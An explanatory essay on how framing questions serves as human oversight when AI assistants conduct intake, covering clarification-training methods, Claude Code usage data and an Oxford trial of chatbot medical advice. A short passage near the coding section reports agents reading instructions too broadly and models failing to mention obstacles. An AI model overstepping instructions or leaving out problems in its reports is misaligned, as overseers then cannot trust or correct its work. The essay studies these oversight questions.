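# Question-framing as human oversight when AI assistants conduct the intake

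## What it means to oversee an AI by framing its questions

Framing means deciding what problem to give an AI assistant, which facts to include, what words to use and what form of answer to allow. Until recently people did nearly all of this, because chatbots only answered the questions people gave them. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand what an AI system is doing and to change or stop the result. Framing could be a form of oversight if asking the right question can keep a bad answer from doing harm.

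AI assistants now do some of the work of intake, the first stage of professional work, in which someone questions the client and turns the answers into a case. The client is the person with the problem, such as a patient, an applicant or a customer. Assistants take histories from patients, interview job applicants and ask programmers about the software they want, and a professional may see the case only after the conversation is over. Much of intake is elicitation, which means getting facts or preferences from people by asking.

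A hypothetical patient has slept badly for six nights and asks a chatbot which sleeping tablet is safest. A steroid the patient started last week is causing the insomnia. Even if the chatbot ranked every sleeping tablet correctly, the patient would still be taking one medicine to treat the side effect of another.

### Problem, facts, wording and form of answer

A patient who asks a chatbot which sleeping tablet to buy has already chosen the problem. They could just as easily have asked why they slept badly last week. Librarians know this pattern and respond to a reader's request with questions of their own, a practice they call the reference interview. Goldin (2026) explains in *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer* that people usually reduce their first question to what they expect the person or system answering it can handle. Someone who thinks chatbots are good at comparing products will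 ask for a comparison of products.

The patient also determines which facts the AI receives, mostly by leaving some out. Nothing in a question about tablets suggests that the steroid matters, so the patient does not mention it. The lawyer Brandan Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, describes the same problem in a contract dispute. A business owner asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract, and the chatbot points her to the relevant paragraph. A lawyer would also ask how she replied to the supplier when she learned the goods would be late. The chatbot can describe the law accurately and still mislead her, because she did not think to mention her reply.

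The wording of a question can change an AI's answer even when the facts stay the same. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the same clinical trial abstracts and asked about each treatment in a positive form ("Is X safe for Y?") and a negative one ("Is X dangerous for Y?"). Another model then classified each answer's conclusion. Answers to the positive and negative versions agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the models got the positive question twice. Negative wording cut the odds of agreement by about a fifth. The effect is real, but variation between runs was a bigger source of disagreement, since even the identical question drew different conclusions in nearly a quarter of pairs. The effect of wording grew when a simulated patient kept pressing the same view over several turns. The models, which included GPT-5.1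 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

A question can also limit the form of the answer. "Name one tablet" leaves the assistant no room to reply "none, until your doctor has looked at the steroid" or to ask about new medicines. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, studied how such limits affect triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. On one asthma case, they changed only the answer format. When three of the five models had to choose among four lettered options, they picked the emergency option in 0, 4 and 6 of their 25 attempts. When they could write freely, they recommended emergency care every time. The other two models were right in both formats.

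A second experiment by the same team favored forced letter choices, although the first had seemed to favor free text. Six models assessed 60 cases written in patients' language and were right 84.4% of the time when they had to choose a letter, against 78.7% when they answered in prose. Some of the gap may come from the marking, because judges had to assign each prose answer to one of the four letters. On the four clearest emergencies, every prose answer that the judges marked as not urgent enough had told the patient to get seen the same day. The design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

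For framing, the content of the free-text answers matters more than the score. By a keyword count, 60% of them made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included at least one direct question to the patient. A single-letter answer has no room for either. With a free-text answer, the sleepless patient would at least have a chance of reading "unless you have recently started a new medicine".

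### Schön on setting a problem and solving it

Choosing the problem differs in kind from the rest of framing, and the best-known account of why is Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). Schön argued that professional practice seldom begins with a settled goal. He was rejecting a view he called Technical Rationality, in which a professional starts with such a goal and picks the best available means to it. Planners deciding what road to build, for example, face geography, money and politics all mixed together. They can use engineering to work out the best way to build the road only after they have somehow decided which road they want. If the road then destroys a neighbourhood, they face uncertainty again.

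Schön called the earlier work problem setting. Practitioners name what they will attend to, draw a boundary around it, and decide what is wrong and in which direction to change it. Problem solving then works inside that boundary. For example, ranking sleeping tablets is problem solving, and a better ranking does not help with the problem-setting question of whether the patient's trouble has anything to do with tablets.

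The road example also counts against treating framing as a single act at the start. An early result can show the practitioner that the problem was a different one, so someone has to be in a position to notice this and ask again. Schön also didn't assume that professionals set problems well. He wrote that some dismiss people who resist their help with labels such as "problem tenant", which protects the professionals' confidence in their standard methods but harms the client. His argument, which rests on examples, makes a good case that someone has to set the problem before technique is useful, but it doesn't establish whether setting the problem gives that person control over what happens next.

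### Who asks, who answers and who reviews

Under *professional framing*, the professional questions the client and then asks the AI a question. For example, a doctor hears that a patient is sleeping badly, asks what changed last week, learns that the patient started a steroid, and asks the assistant whether taking it in the morning would help. The AI therefore works on a problem that a trained person has set. But if the doctor forgets to ask about new medicines, the assistant has no more information than the patient alone would have given it.

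Under *client framing*, the patient types the question and reads the answer at home. This is already common in law. Davies cites a 2026 survey by the legal software company Clio, in which nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) also reports that more clients are turning to AI for guidance before they begin working with a lawyer. Clients then bring their framing to the professional. Davies sometimes receives 20 pages of AI research from a client with one question, such as whether a court can dismiss a charge. The research might rest on a Tennessee ruling when the charge is in Kansas, and the lawyer has to check whether it applies. Nobody has yet asked how the police behaved or which part of their conduct seemed improper to the client.

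Under *AI intake*, the AI interviews the client and the professional reviews the case. This could well help the sleepless patient, because a standard medical history covers current medicines. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) includes them in the notes that its AI interviewer prepares for a doctor. But the AI, within its developers' instructions, now decides which answers to follow up, and it names the problem when it writes up the case. If it asks only about long-term medicines and the patient answers truthfully, the doctor receives a record of insomnia that looks complete but omits the steroid.

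### Four conditions for effective oversight

Comparing these arrangements requires a standard for effective oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive one from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that a person can reliably avert a harm only if they have causal power (some available action would avert it), epistemic access (they know which action to take and when), self-control (they are able to carry it out) and fitting intentions (they want to). A person's oversight is effective, on this account, if and only if all four conditions hold. Effectiveness comes in degrees, so the practical question is whether a person meets the conditions well enough for the setting. The paper leaves open how much is enough.

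*Causal power* means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Someone who frames a question must be able to change the answer by changing the question, or else be free to reject the answer. The sleepless patient is free to reject it, since nobody can make the patient buy the tablet. The experiments on wording and answer format are limited evidence of causal power. They show that the asker affects the output, but an asker who cannot predict the direction of the effect has little control over it. A doctor who reviews an AI's intake can overrule its conclusion, but also needs a way to contact the patient if a fact is missing.

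*Epistemic access* means sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of the decision situation. This is demanding for a framer, who needs much of that knowledge before getting an answer. To mention the steroid, the patient must already suspect that it matters. A doctor can find out about it without that suspicion by routinely asking every patient with a new complaint about new medicines. Power and knowledge may also be hard to separate in practice. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on oversight of a drone, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. This finding is about participants' perceptions, not how well they oversaw the drone.

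*Self-control* means that the person can decide on any of the available courses and follow through, which includes keeping attention on the task. Exhaustion undermines it, and a patient on the sixth bad night is not well placed to question the first name on a list. Two habits of mind matter here, and both also damage epistemic access:

- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues note that it becomes more likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere.
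- Anchoring is the pull of the first account or suggestion a person sees on that person's later judgement. In their example, a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to rate the defendant as high-risk, and notices the evidence that fits the score.

Two proposed remedies for anchoring are to make people think about the case for a while before they decide, or to withhold the AI's output until they have made up their minds. Doctors do some of that thinking when they have to compose the question themselves, but not when they open a finished case with a diagnosis in it, unless the software hides the diagnosis at first.

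*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risk and gives due weight to the other interests involved. A framer with a stake in the answer may lack such intentions without any ill will. The patient wants to sleep and hopes for a tablet, so "which one is safest?" is a more attractive question than "do I need one?". Professionals can also have a stake. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must guard against unfair hiring and also invite only the best candidates, duties that conflict when fairness means inviting someone who looks weaker on paper.

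### Three views of where control should sit

Brooke Loesby, a former large-firm lawyer who now coaches attorneys, thinks framing can keep the professional in charge. Her opinion essay *The Curiosity Prompt* appeared in the American Bar Association's *ABA Journal* but does not speak for the association. She tells lawyers to add "Ask me what else you need to know" to any request. The model then prompts the lawyer for more information before it answers. She says this reduces invented answers, because the model guesses less, and keeps the lawyer "in full control of the facts, the framing and the final analysis".

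Loesby argues from coaching experience and reports no test. Her claim about facts is stronger than her claim about framing. The lawyer remains the source of every fact, but the model's questions now help determine which facts come up, which is part of framing. To protect confidentiality, she suggests describing matters in general terms and altering details that do not affect the legal analysis, but this requires the lawyer to judge what is material before the model has asked anything. The technique would probably still have helped the sleepless patient, who could have answered a question about new medicines without knowing why it mattered.

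Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, wants an AI to ask questions that improve the thinking of the person who has to judge its answer, whereas Loesby's model asks questions in order to give a better answer. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) proposes that an AI should sometimes act as a "provocateur", which criticises a person's work instead of completing it. It would ask where the argument is weak, what the person has assumed, and whether the task is worth doing. It would ask the sleepless patient why a tablet seems to be the solution, which would lead the patient to reconsider what the problem is.

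Sarkar's evidence comes mostly from education. In one study he cites, software that periodically asked students critical questions lastingly improved their reading comprehension. He acknowledges that such results may not carry over to professional work, that constant criticism would frustrate people, and that no benchmark tasks yet exist for judging how well an AI provokes critical thinking. Vedadi and colleagues, the team behind Google's medical interviewer AMIE, place human control after the interview, when a physician who took no part in it reviews the case, edits it where necessary and stays accountable for the decision.

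## How assistants are trained to ask questions, and how coding assistants use them

Most chatbots answer an incomplete request without asking for the missing information. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 250 real requests to a commercial assistant. They rewrote each request twice, first making the user's aim unclear and then also removing most of the details. A request for a summary in five bullet points ended up as "Help me work on this article". Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question about at most 8.8% of the requests with an unclear aim and at most 10.8% of those also missing most details. Larger models did not consistently ask more. Models released since then may behave differently.

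The models can ask questions when told to. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the seven, asked questions on 2.0% of the requests with the least detail, and on 47.2% once the researchers added a prompt that encouraged questions. But with that prompt it also asked them on 42.8% of the requests that were already complete, so it was asking more often whether or not a question was needed.

### Why rewarding single replies teaches guessing

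Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People, or a model that predicts people's preferences, score the assistant's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the habit of guessing to scoring each reply by itself, as the usual version of this method does.

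Suppose the sleepless patient asks for the safest tablet, and the model could reply with a ranked list or with "Have you started any new medicine?" A rater who compares only these two replies will probably prefer the list, because it answers the request. The question helps a turn later, when the patient mentions the steroid, but the rater has already scored it by then. After many such comparisons, the model learns to assume the missing facts and answer. Adding up the scores of all the replies doesn't solve this, since every reply can look good while the conversation deals with the wrong problem.

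Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single example they picked, a request for a short program that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not asked for. The other asked about the user's preferences first. A judge that scored immediate helpfulness preferred the code. A judge that scored correctness gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question clearly outscored the code only when the score also covered the turns that followed.

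Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for their low figures. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B with a reward for the information its questions uncovered, and it asked questions in response to 91.2% of the least detailed requests and only 5.2% of the complete ones. A different reward can therefore produce well-timed questions, at least with a cooperative simulated user. The experiment does not prove that scoring single replies caused models' original reluctance to ask.

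### How CollabLLM rewards a question

CollabLLM is a training method from researchers at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech. It scores a reply by the conversation that the reply leads to:

1. The model reads the conversation so far and writes several candidate replies.
2. A second language model plays the user and continues the conversation from each candidate. The researchers sampled three continuations per candidate and looked up to two turns ahead.
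3. A formula scores each of the resulting conversations as a whole, and the average score becomes the candidate's reward.
4. Training makes candidates with high rewards more likely.

Wu and colleagues call the result a multiturn-aware reward. In words, the formula is:

*reward for a reply = average over the sampled continuations of (task score + engagement score − length penalty)*

The task score compares the final product with the researchers' reference, for example by running the code against its tests. The engagement score is a language model's rating of how well the assistant interacts with the user, from 0 to 1. The length penalty is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the conversation multiplied by a constant, λ, and capped at 1. For coding and mathematics the researchers set λ to 0.0005, so a 1,000-token conversation has a penalty of 0.5 and the penalty reaches its cap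 at 2,000 tokens. For documents, which vary more in length, they set λ to 0.0001.

This formula can reward a question about new medicines based on the turns that follow it, but only if the simulated patient has a steroid to mention.

CollabLLM simulated the user with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt included the finished document or the full problem, which gave the model the user's goal. It instructed the model to play a user who is vague early on to save effort, makes occasional mistakes such as a misspelling or a wrong date, mentions preferences, and ends the chat when satisfied or when they see that the assistant cannot help.

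The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on three tasks. In the first, the assistant helped write a document, and the score measured how closely the document's wording matched a real article. The other two were programming problems and hard mathematics problems. The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions, and the CollabLLM version that kept learning from simulated conversations during training.

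| Measure, with simulated users | Original model | Original model, told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target article (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: code passing its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues summarise the first three rows as an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the prompted model. In mathematics, the number of correct answers rose from 25 to 33 out of 200. The jump in interactivity is much larger, but a language model awards that score too, and it is instructed to give top marks only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". Since training also rewarded engagement, some of the rise may reflect the model learning to produce responses that such a judge scores highly. Looking ahead did help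 on the document task, where results were worse when the researchers removed the simulated future turns but kept the same components in the reward.

The version trained on programming also asked for clarification more often than the original model when the researchers gave it questions about short stories. It asked about 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original, but it also asked unnecessarily about 27.7% of the clear ones, compared with 9.6%.

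In the test with real users, 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight exchanges. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and its users spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model. They rated their finished document 9 or 10 in 56.9% of cases, compared with 39.3% for the original. One participant liked its way of "making you think of things you never thought of", and another complained that it asked for information they had already given. Satisfaction is a reasonable measure for a blog post, but it would be a poor one for the sleepless patient, who might be satisfied with just the name of a tablet.

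### The developers' share of the framing

Under professional framing, the doctor decides which facts are worth asking about. When a trained AI assistant asks the questions instead, its developers have already made much of that decision through the reward, the simulated user and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation).

The reward determines how useful a question must be for the assistant to ask it. In CollabLLM, a higher λ penalizes long exchanges more, so a question has to contribute more to be worth asking. Developers can set a similar threshold without any training. *ECLAIR* (Murzaku, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides when Adobe's assistant for business data should ask for clarification. Its main goal was to avoid unnecessary questions, which annoy users. On 100 difficult queries, about 90% of the system's decisions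 to ask were right by the annotators' standard, compared with 73% for a simpler method. But it missed 36.5% of the queries that needed a question, compared with 16.7% for the simpler method. That may be a sensible tradeoff when the worst outcome is a report on the wrong dataset, but a medical interviewer would need to accept many more unnecessary questions in order to miss fewer necessary ones.

The simulated user determines which kinds of user silence the model learns to handle. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model that differed only in their simulated user, then had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. The copy trained with a language model playing the user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained version, no detectable gain. The copy trained with a simulator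 built from real people's messages to chatbots won 58.1%. The choice of simulated user can therefore determine whether real users benefit. The user study followed CollabLLM's protocol but used a different model and reward, so the 50.6% result is not a failed replication of CollabLLM.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a likely reason when they gave the same customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave complete information early, and the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. An interviewer trained on simulated patients who list every medicine in their first message gets little practice at asking about a steroid the patient hasn't mentioned.

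The system prompt is the easiest of these to change, but its effect is limited. CollabLLM's prompt describes an assistant that always asks for clarification when a message is unclear. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar instruction on booking tasks with parts of the customer's replies blanked out. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a gap, but the success rate rose by only 1.9 points for an untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for a trained one. The agents could not tell what was missing, and flagged about half of the details they had already received as missing.

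In Sterz and colleagues' terms, developers have considerable causal power over these interviews but very little epistemic access to individual ones. They can make the assistant ask every patient about new medicines, but they will never know that a particular patient started a steroid last week. The doctor reviewing the case may be able to find that out, but has no say in the reward or the simulated user.

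### What one question is worth

CollabLLM rewards questions through their effect on the finished work. Another approach is to estimate how much each question would reveal before asking it. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, do this while the assistant is in use, with no extra training. The model lists possible explanations, drafts several questions, and asks the one with the highest expected information gain:

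*expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer*

The method measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. With two possible explanations, entropy is 0 when one is certain and 1 when they are equally likely. If their probabilities are *p* and 1 − *p*, entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

The sleepless patient example works here too, with invented numbers. Before any questions, the model assigns a 10% probability to a new medicine being the cause. It predicts that 90% of patients whose insomnia comes from a new medicine would answer yes to "Have you started any new medicine?", compared with 20% of the others.

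- Before the answer, a probability of 10% gives an uncertainty of 0.469 bits.
- The chance of a yes is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.27. A yes raises the probability of a medicine to 0.09 / 0.27, or 33%, and the uncertainty to 0.918 bits.
- The chance of a no is 0.73. A no lowers the probability to 0.01 / 0.73, or 1.4%, and the uncertainty to 0.104 bits.
- The average uncertainty after the answer is 0.27 × 0.918 + 0.73 × 0.104 = 0.324 bits.

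The expected gain is therefore 0.469 − 0.324, or about 0.145 bits. A "yes" increases the model's uncertainty because it turns an unlikely explanation into a serious one. The question is still worth asking because a "no" is more common and nearly rules out the medicine.

An unpredictable answer can still be uninformative. If half of all patients would say yes to a question whatever the cause of their insomnia, the answer doesn't help identify the cause. In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, a player trying to guess a celebrity's identity asks whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal. The player can't predict the answer, and would still be unsure of it after learning who the celebrity was.

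The calculation worked well in 20 Questions, with a language model giving the answers. GPT-4o identified 93 of 100 animals with the full method and 45 when the researchers simply prompted it to ask informative questions. When it used its own judgement to choose from the same candidate questions as the full method, it identified 70.

The method scores a question only by what the answer would reveal about explanations the model already considers. Suppose the model's list of causes for insomnia contains stress, caffeine and noise, but no medicines. Asking about medicines then scores nothing, because even a yes leaves their probability at zero, unless the answer happens to help distinguish between the listed causes. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to be overconfident about a few possibilities. They therefore prompt for varied batches of explanations, which makes the model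 less likely to miss a useful one, and discard those that conflict with earlier answers. But the model still writes the list, and so still does what Schön calls setting the problem.

Information gain also ignores how much harm a mistake would do. It can therefore undervalue questions about red flags, which are symptoms or facts that point to a serious condition and that a competent interviewer should ask about. If one patient in 1,000 has an emergency, even a question that revealed with certainty whether a patient had one would gain only about 0.011 bits, less than a tenth of the gain from the question about new medicines. A doctor asks it anyway, because missing the emergency could kill the patient. Developers can also take this harm into account. As Choudhury and colleagues explain, the general framework lets its user maximise any measure of usefulness, and information gain is just the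 most common choice.

Researchers have since turned information gain into a training reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that learns which questions get the most informative answers from a simulated user. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), the simulated user knows the true intent behind each request, and the dataset supplies the correct final answer. Real intake has no correct answer supplied in advance, and the correct explanation may be one that neither the patient nor the model has identified.

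### Coding assistants that question the programmer

With a coding assistant, the person who answers the questions is often the professional who will check the result. This should make oversight easier than in medicine, because the programmer sees each question and can object to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write and run programs on the user's computer. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, it needs permission to edit files, run commands or read files outside the folder where it started, and the user can stop it at any time. The user can also turn on automatic approval, which lets it take many steps without asking.

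Plan Mode moves the approval earlier. The agent studies the code and proposes a plan, which the programmer accepts or changes before the agent edits anything. A programmer who wanted a slow page fixed can see from the plan that the agent intends to rewrite the database, and can redirect it. But the agent writes the plan, so the programmer has to notice anything the plan leaves out.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A second Claude model sorted the reasons for stopping. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches that Claude Code itself had proposed. Another 21% of stops were to gather test results or other diagnostic information,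 and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

People with about ten sessions' experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Use of full automatic approval also rose with experience, from about 20% of the time among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets both changes as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. People still using the tool after 750 sessions are also probably those it suits best.

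Users' reasons for interrupting are more informative about framing than the interruption rates. In 32% of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, having happened to notice that the agent had gone ahead without something they knew. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements.

Anthropic says an agent's own pauses are an important kind of oversight and that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. It also acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A pause protects the user only if the agent recognises that it needs one and reports what has gone wrong, and an agent may fail to do either. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had read routine instructions too broadly, and in November it reported that its GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles more often in two tests.

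A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a model to read about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The planning figure is weaker evidence that people still set the problem than it looks, because it measures who made each decision, and a programmer who picks the second of three approaches may have made a decision without having framed it.

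People who framed their requests well also got better results. Sessions reached verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and between 28% and 33% of the time when the user was rated intermediate or higher. The ratings took into account how precisely users directed the agent, what they asked it to check, and who corrected whom. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, so easier tasks alone probably don't explain the gap. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a smooth session can make its user look more expert. The study also cannot show whether programmers keep their expertise while the agent does the coding. Trials of learning to program with AI address that question more directly.

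Programming suits this kind of oversight because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, and can usually undo a bad change. Anthropic warns that the move from approving steps to monitoring may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Whether the menu steers the answer

Developers have practical reasons to ask multiple-choice questions. CollabLLM's system prompt recommends them because they are quick to answer. Choudhury and colleagues use only multiple-choice questions because that makes the uncertainty easier to calculate. In Adobe's assistant, the options appear as buttons, and the label on the button the user clicks becomes the clarification. If a user asks about "TEST", for example, the user can choose between a segment and a dataset with that name.

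That works when the list is complete, as a list from a database may be. The risk is greater when the model has to invent the options. A programmer who sees three ways to speed up a slow query may compare them carefully and never mention that the program no longer needs the query. Anchoring makes this likely in principle, but how often it happens is unknown. Murzaku and colleagues measured whether their system asked at the right times and how closely its questions matched those of human annotators. Anthropic counted how often its agent offered a choice. Neither compared people's answers with and without a list of options. A direct test would give two groups of programmers the same questions, the first with a menu and the second with an empty text box, and count how often the second group named something that the menu lacked.

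Two earlier experiments offer some indirect evidence. *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (Tix, 2024) reports a pilot and a larger study, both run when the main public chatbots did not ask follow-up questions by default. Participants requested a one-page document, answered the system's questions about it, and then compared a version that used their answers with one written from the request alone. Asking questions had clear benefits, both for which document people preferred and for how they described the experience. The benefits were greater with stronger models, especially GPT-4. Participants could probably recognise their own details in one of the documents, which may have biased them towards it.

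Tix's participants also found more value in questions that were open-ended, made them think or offered a new insight into their request than in questions that only gathered information. Menus work best for gathering information. An open question such as "What changed before the page became slow?" takes longer to answer, but it lets the programmer name a cause the agent has not considered.

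## Members of the public framing their own medical questions: the Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well client framing works when people ask a chatbot about their health. Their randomised trial, led from the University of Oxford, involved 1,298 adults in the UK and was published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

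Each participant read a medical scenario and decided what to do as if they had the symptoms at home. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The scenarios included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

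Participants answered two questions about each scenario. The first asked which service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. An answer was correct only if it matched the choice the three doctors had agreed on. The second asked them to name every condition relevant to that choice. To mark it, the researchers combined differential diagnoses from four other doctors, each a list of the conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. An answer was correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list. Participants lost no marks for wrong guesses, and the marking allowed for misspellings.

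People using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out at about 47% of cases. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of service. About 43% of those choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

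### Where the relevant condition got lost

The models did far better without the participants, naming a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenario and the same two questions. The table compares that rate with how often each model named a relevant condition at any point in its conversations with participants.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation | Difference |
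|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 29.0 points |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32.2 points |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 17.6 points |
| Average | 94.9% | 68.6% | 26.3 points |

So about 26 percentage points were lost because the model didn't name a relevant condition during the conversation, and at least 34 more because participants' final answers left out a relevant condition the model had named. The second figure is a minimum because some participants may have named a relevant condition that the model never mentioned.

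The first loss, of 26 points, combines the effects of poor framing and the model's own errors. In the direct test, the model received every relevant fact and a request to name all relevant conditions. In conversation, a participant might leave out a fact or ask a narrower question, and the model might also go wrong despite having adequate facts.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users added symptoms later, either because the model asked or on their own initiative. One user with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about stomach pain, but not where it was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

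Several users asked mostly closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" This narrowed the replies, since a model can answer such a question correctly without mentioning gallstones.

Other transcripts contained plain model errors. Twice a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Twice a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

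A New York Times report, reprinted in The Star as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), attributes about half of the mistakes to users. The transcript analysis found only that about half of the sampled conversations began with incomplete information, and some of those users filled in details later. Thirty transcripts are also too few to show how much of the 26 points is due to people and how much to models.

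The second loss happened after the model had named a relevant condition. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. The way the models presented those suggestions may be partly to blame, since the count included even conditions mentioned in passing. Two users seem to have judged the answers as they would a person's, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

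People without medical training may have little else to judge by. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The laypeople rated all the chatbots favourably and about equally, while the physicians saw clearer differences between them. The laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated those answers more accurate and complete. The groups were very small, but the result is consistent with the Oxford trial.

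Better framing would have helped less with the choice of service. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right service only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who passed on every fact could still have expected wrong advice about where to go in about 44% of cases.

### Two descriptions of the same headache

The Star prints the messages of two participants who used GPT-4o for the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario, in which a 20-year-old man suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The first described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. The model suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised a dark room, fluids and painkillers, and seeing a doctor if the symptoms persisted or got worse. The second wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", also mentioned the stiff neck and sensitivity to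 light, and asked what to do. The model replied that it could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage and told the user to go to the emergency room.

Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences". Bean and colleagues also give "suddenly" as an example in their online summary of the trial. One pair of messages can't establish that this word made the difference, though it may well have. In the second message, the person also called the headache the worst ever, said they couldn't concentrate and ended by asking directly for advice. Models can also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next, as Yun and colleagues found with clinical trial abstracts.

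Both the participant's framing and the model's reply were inadequate. The participant had read that the headache was sudden but left this out. Sudden onset is a red flag, and a doctor who read the first message would ask how the headache began. Even without that detail, the symptoms were cause for concern, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis. The model neither mentioned that possibility nor asked a question.

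### Influence over the answer without control of it

The headache messages suggest how much a patient's words can change the advice. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this is causal power without the epistemic access needed to use it. The first participant might have received the right advice by adding a word or two, but had no way of knowing which words to add. The reply did not show that a fact was missing, and someone without medical training would probably have found it sensible.

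A few participants did use framing as a check. One deliberately held back information and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested. Another, whose scenario was renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), corrected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms and then reached the right conclusion. Both had an independent reason to doubt an answer, which the first headache user lacked.

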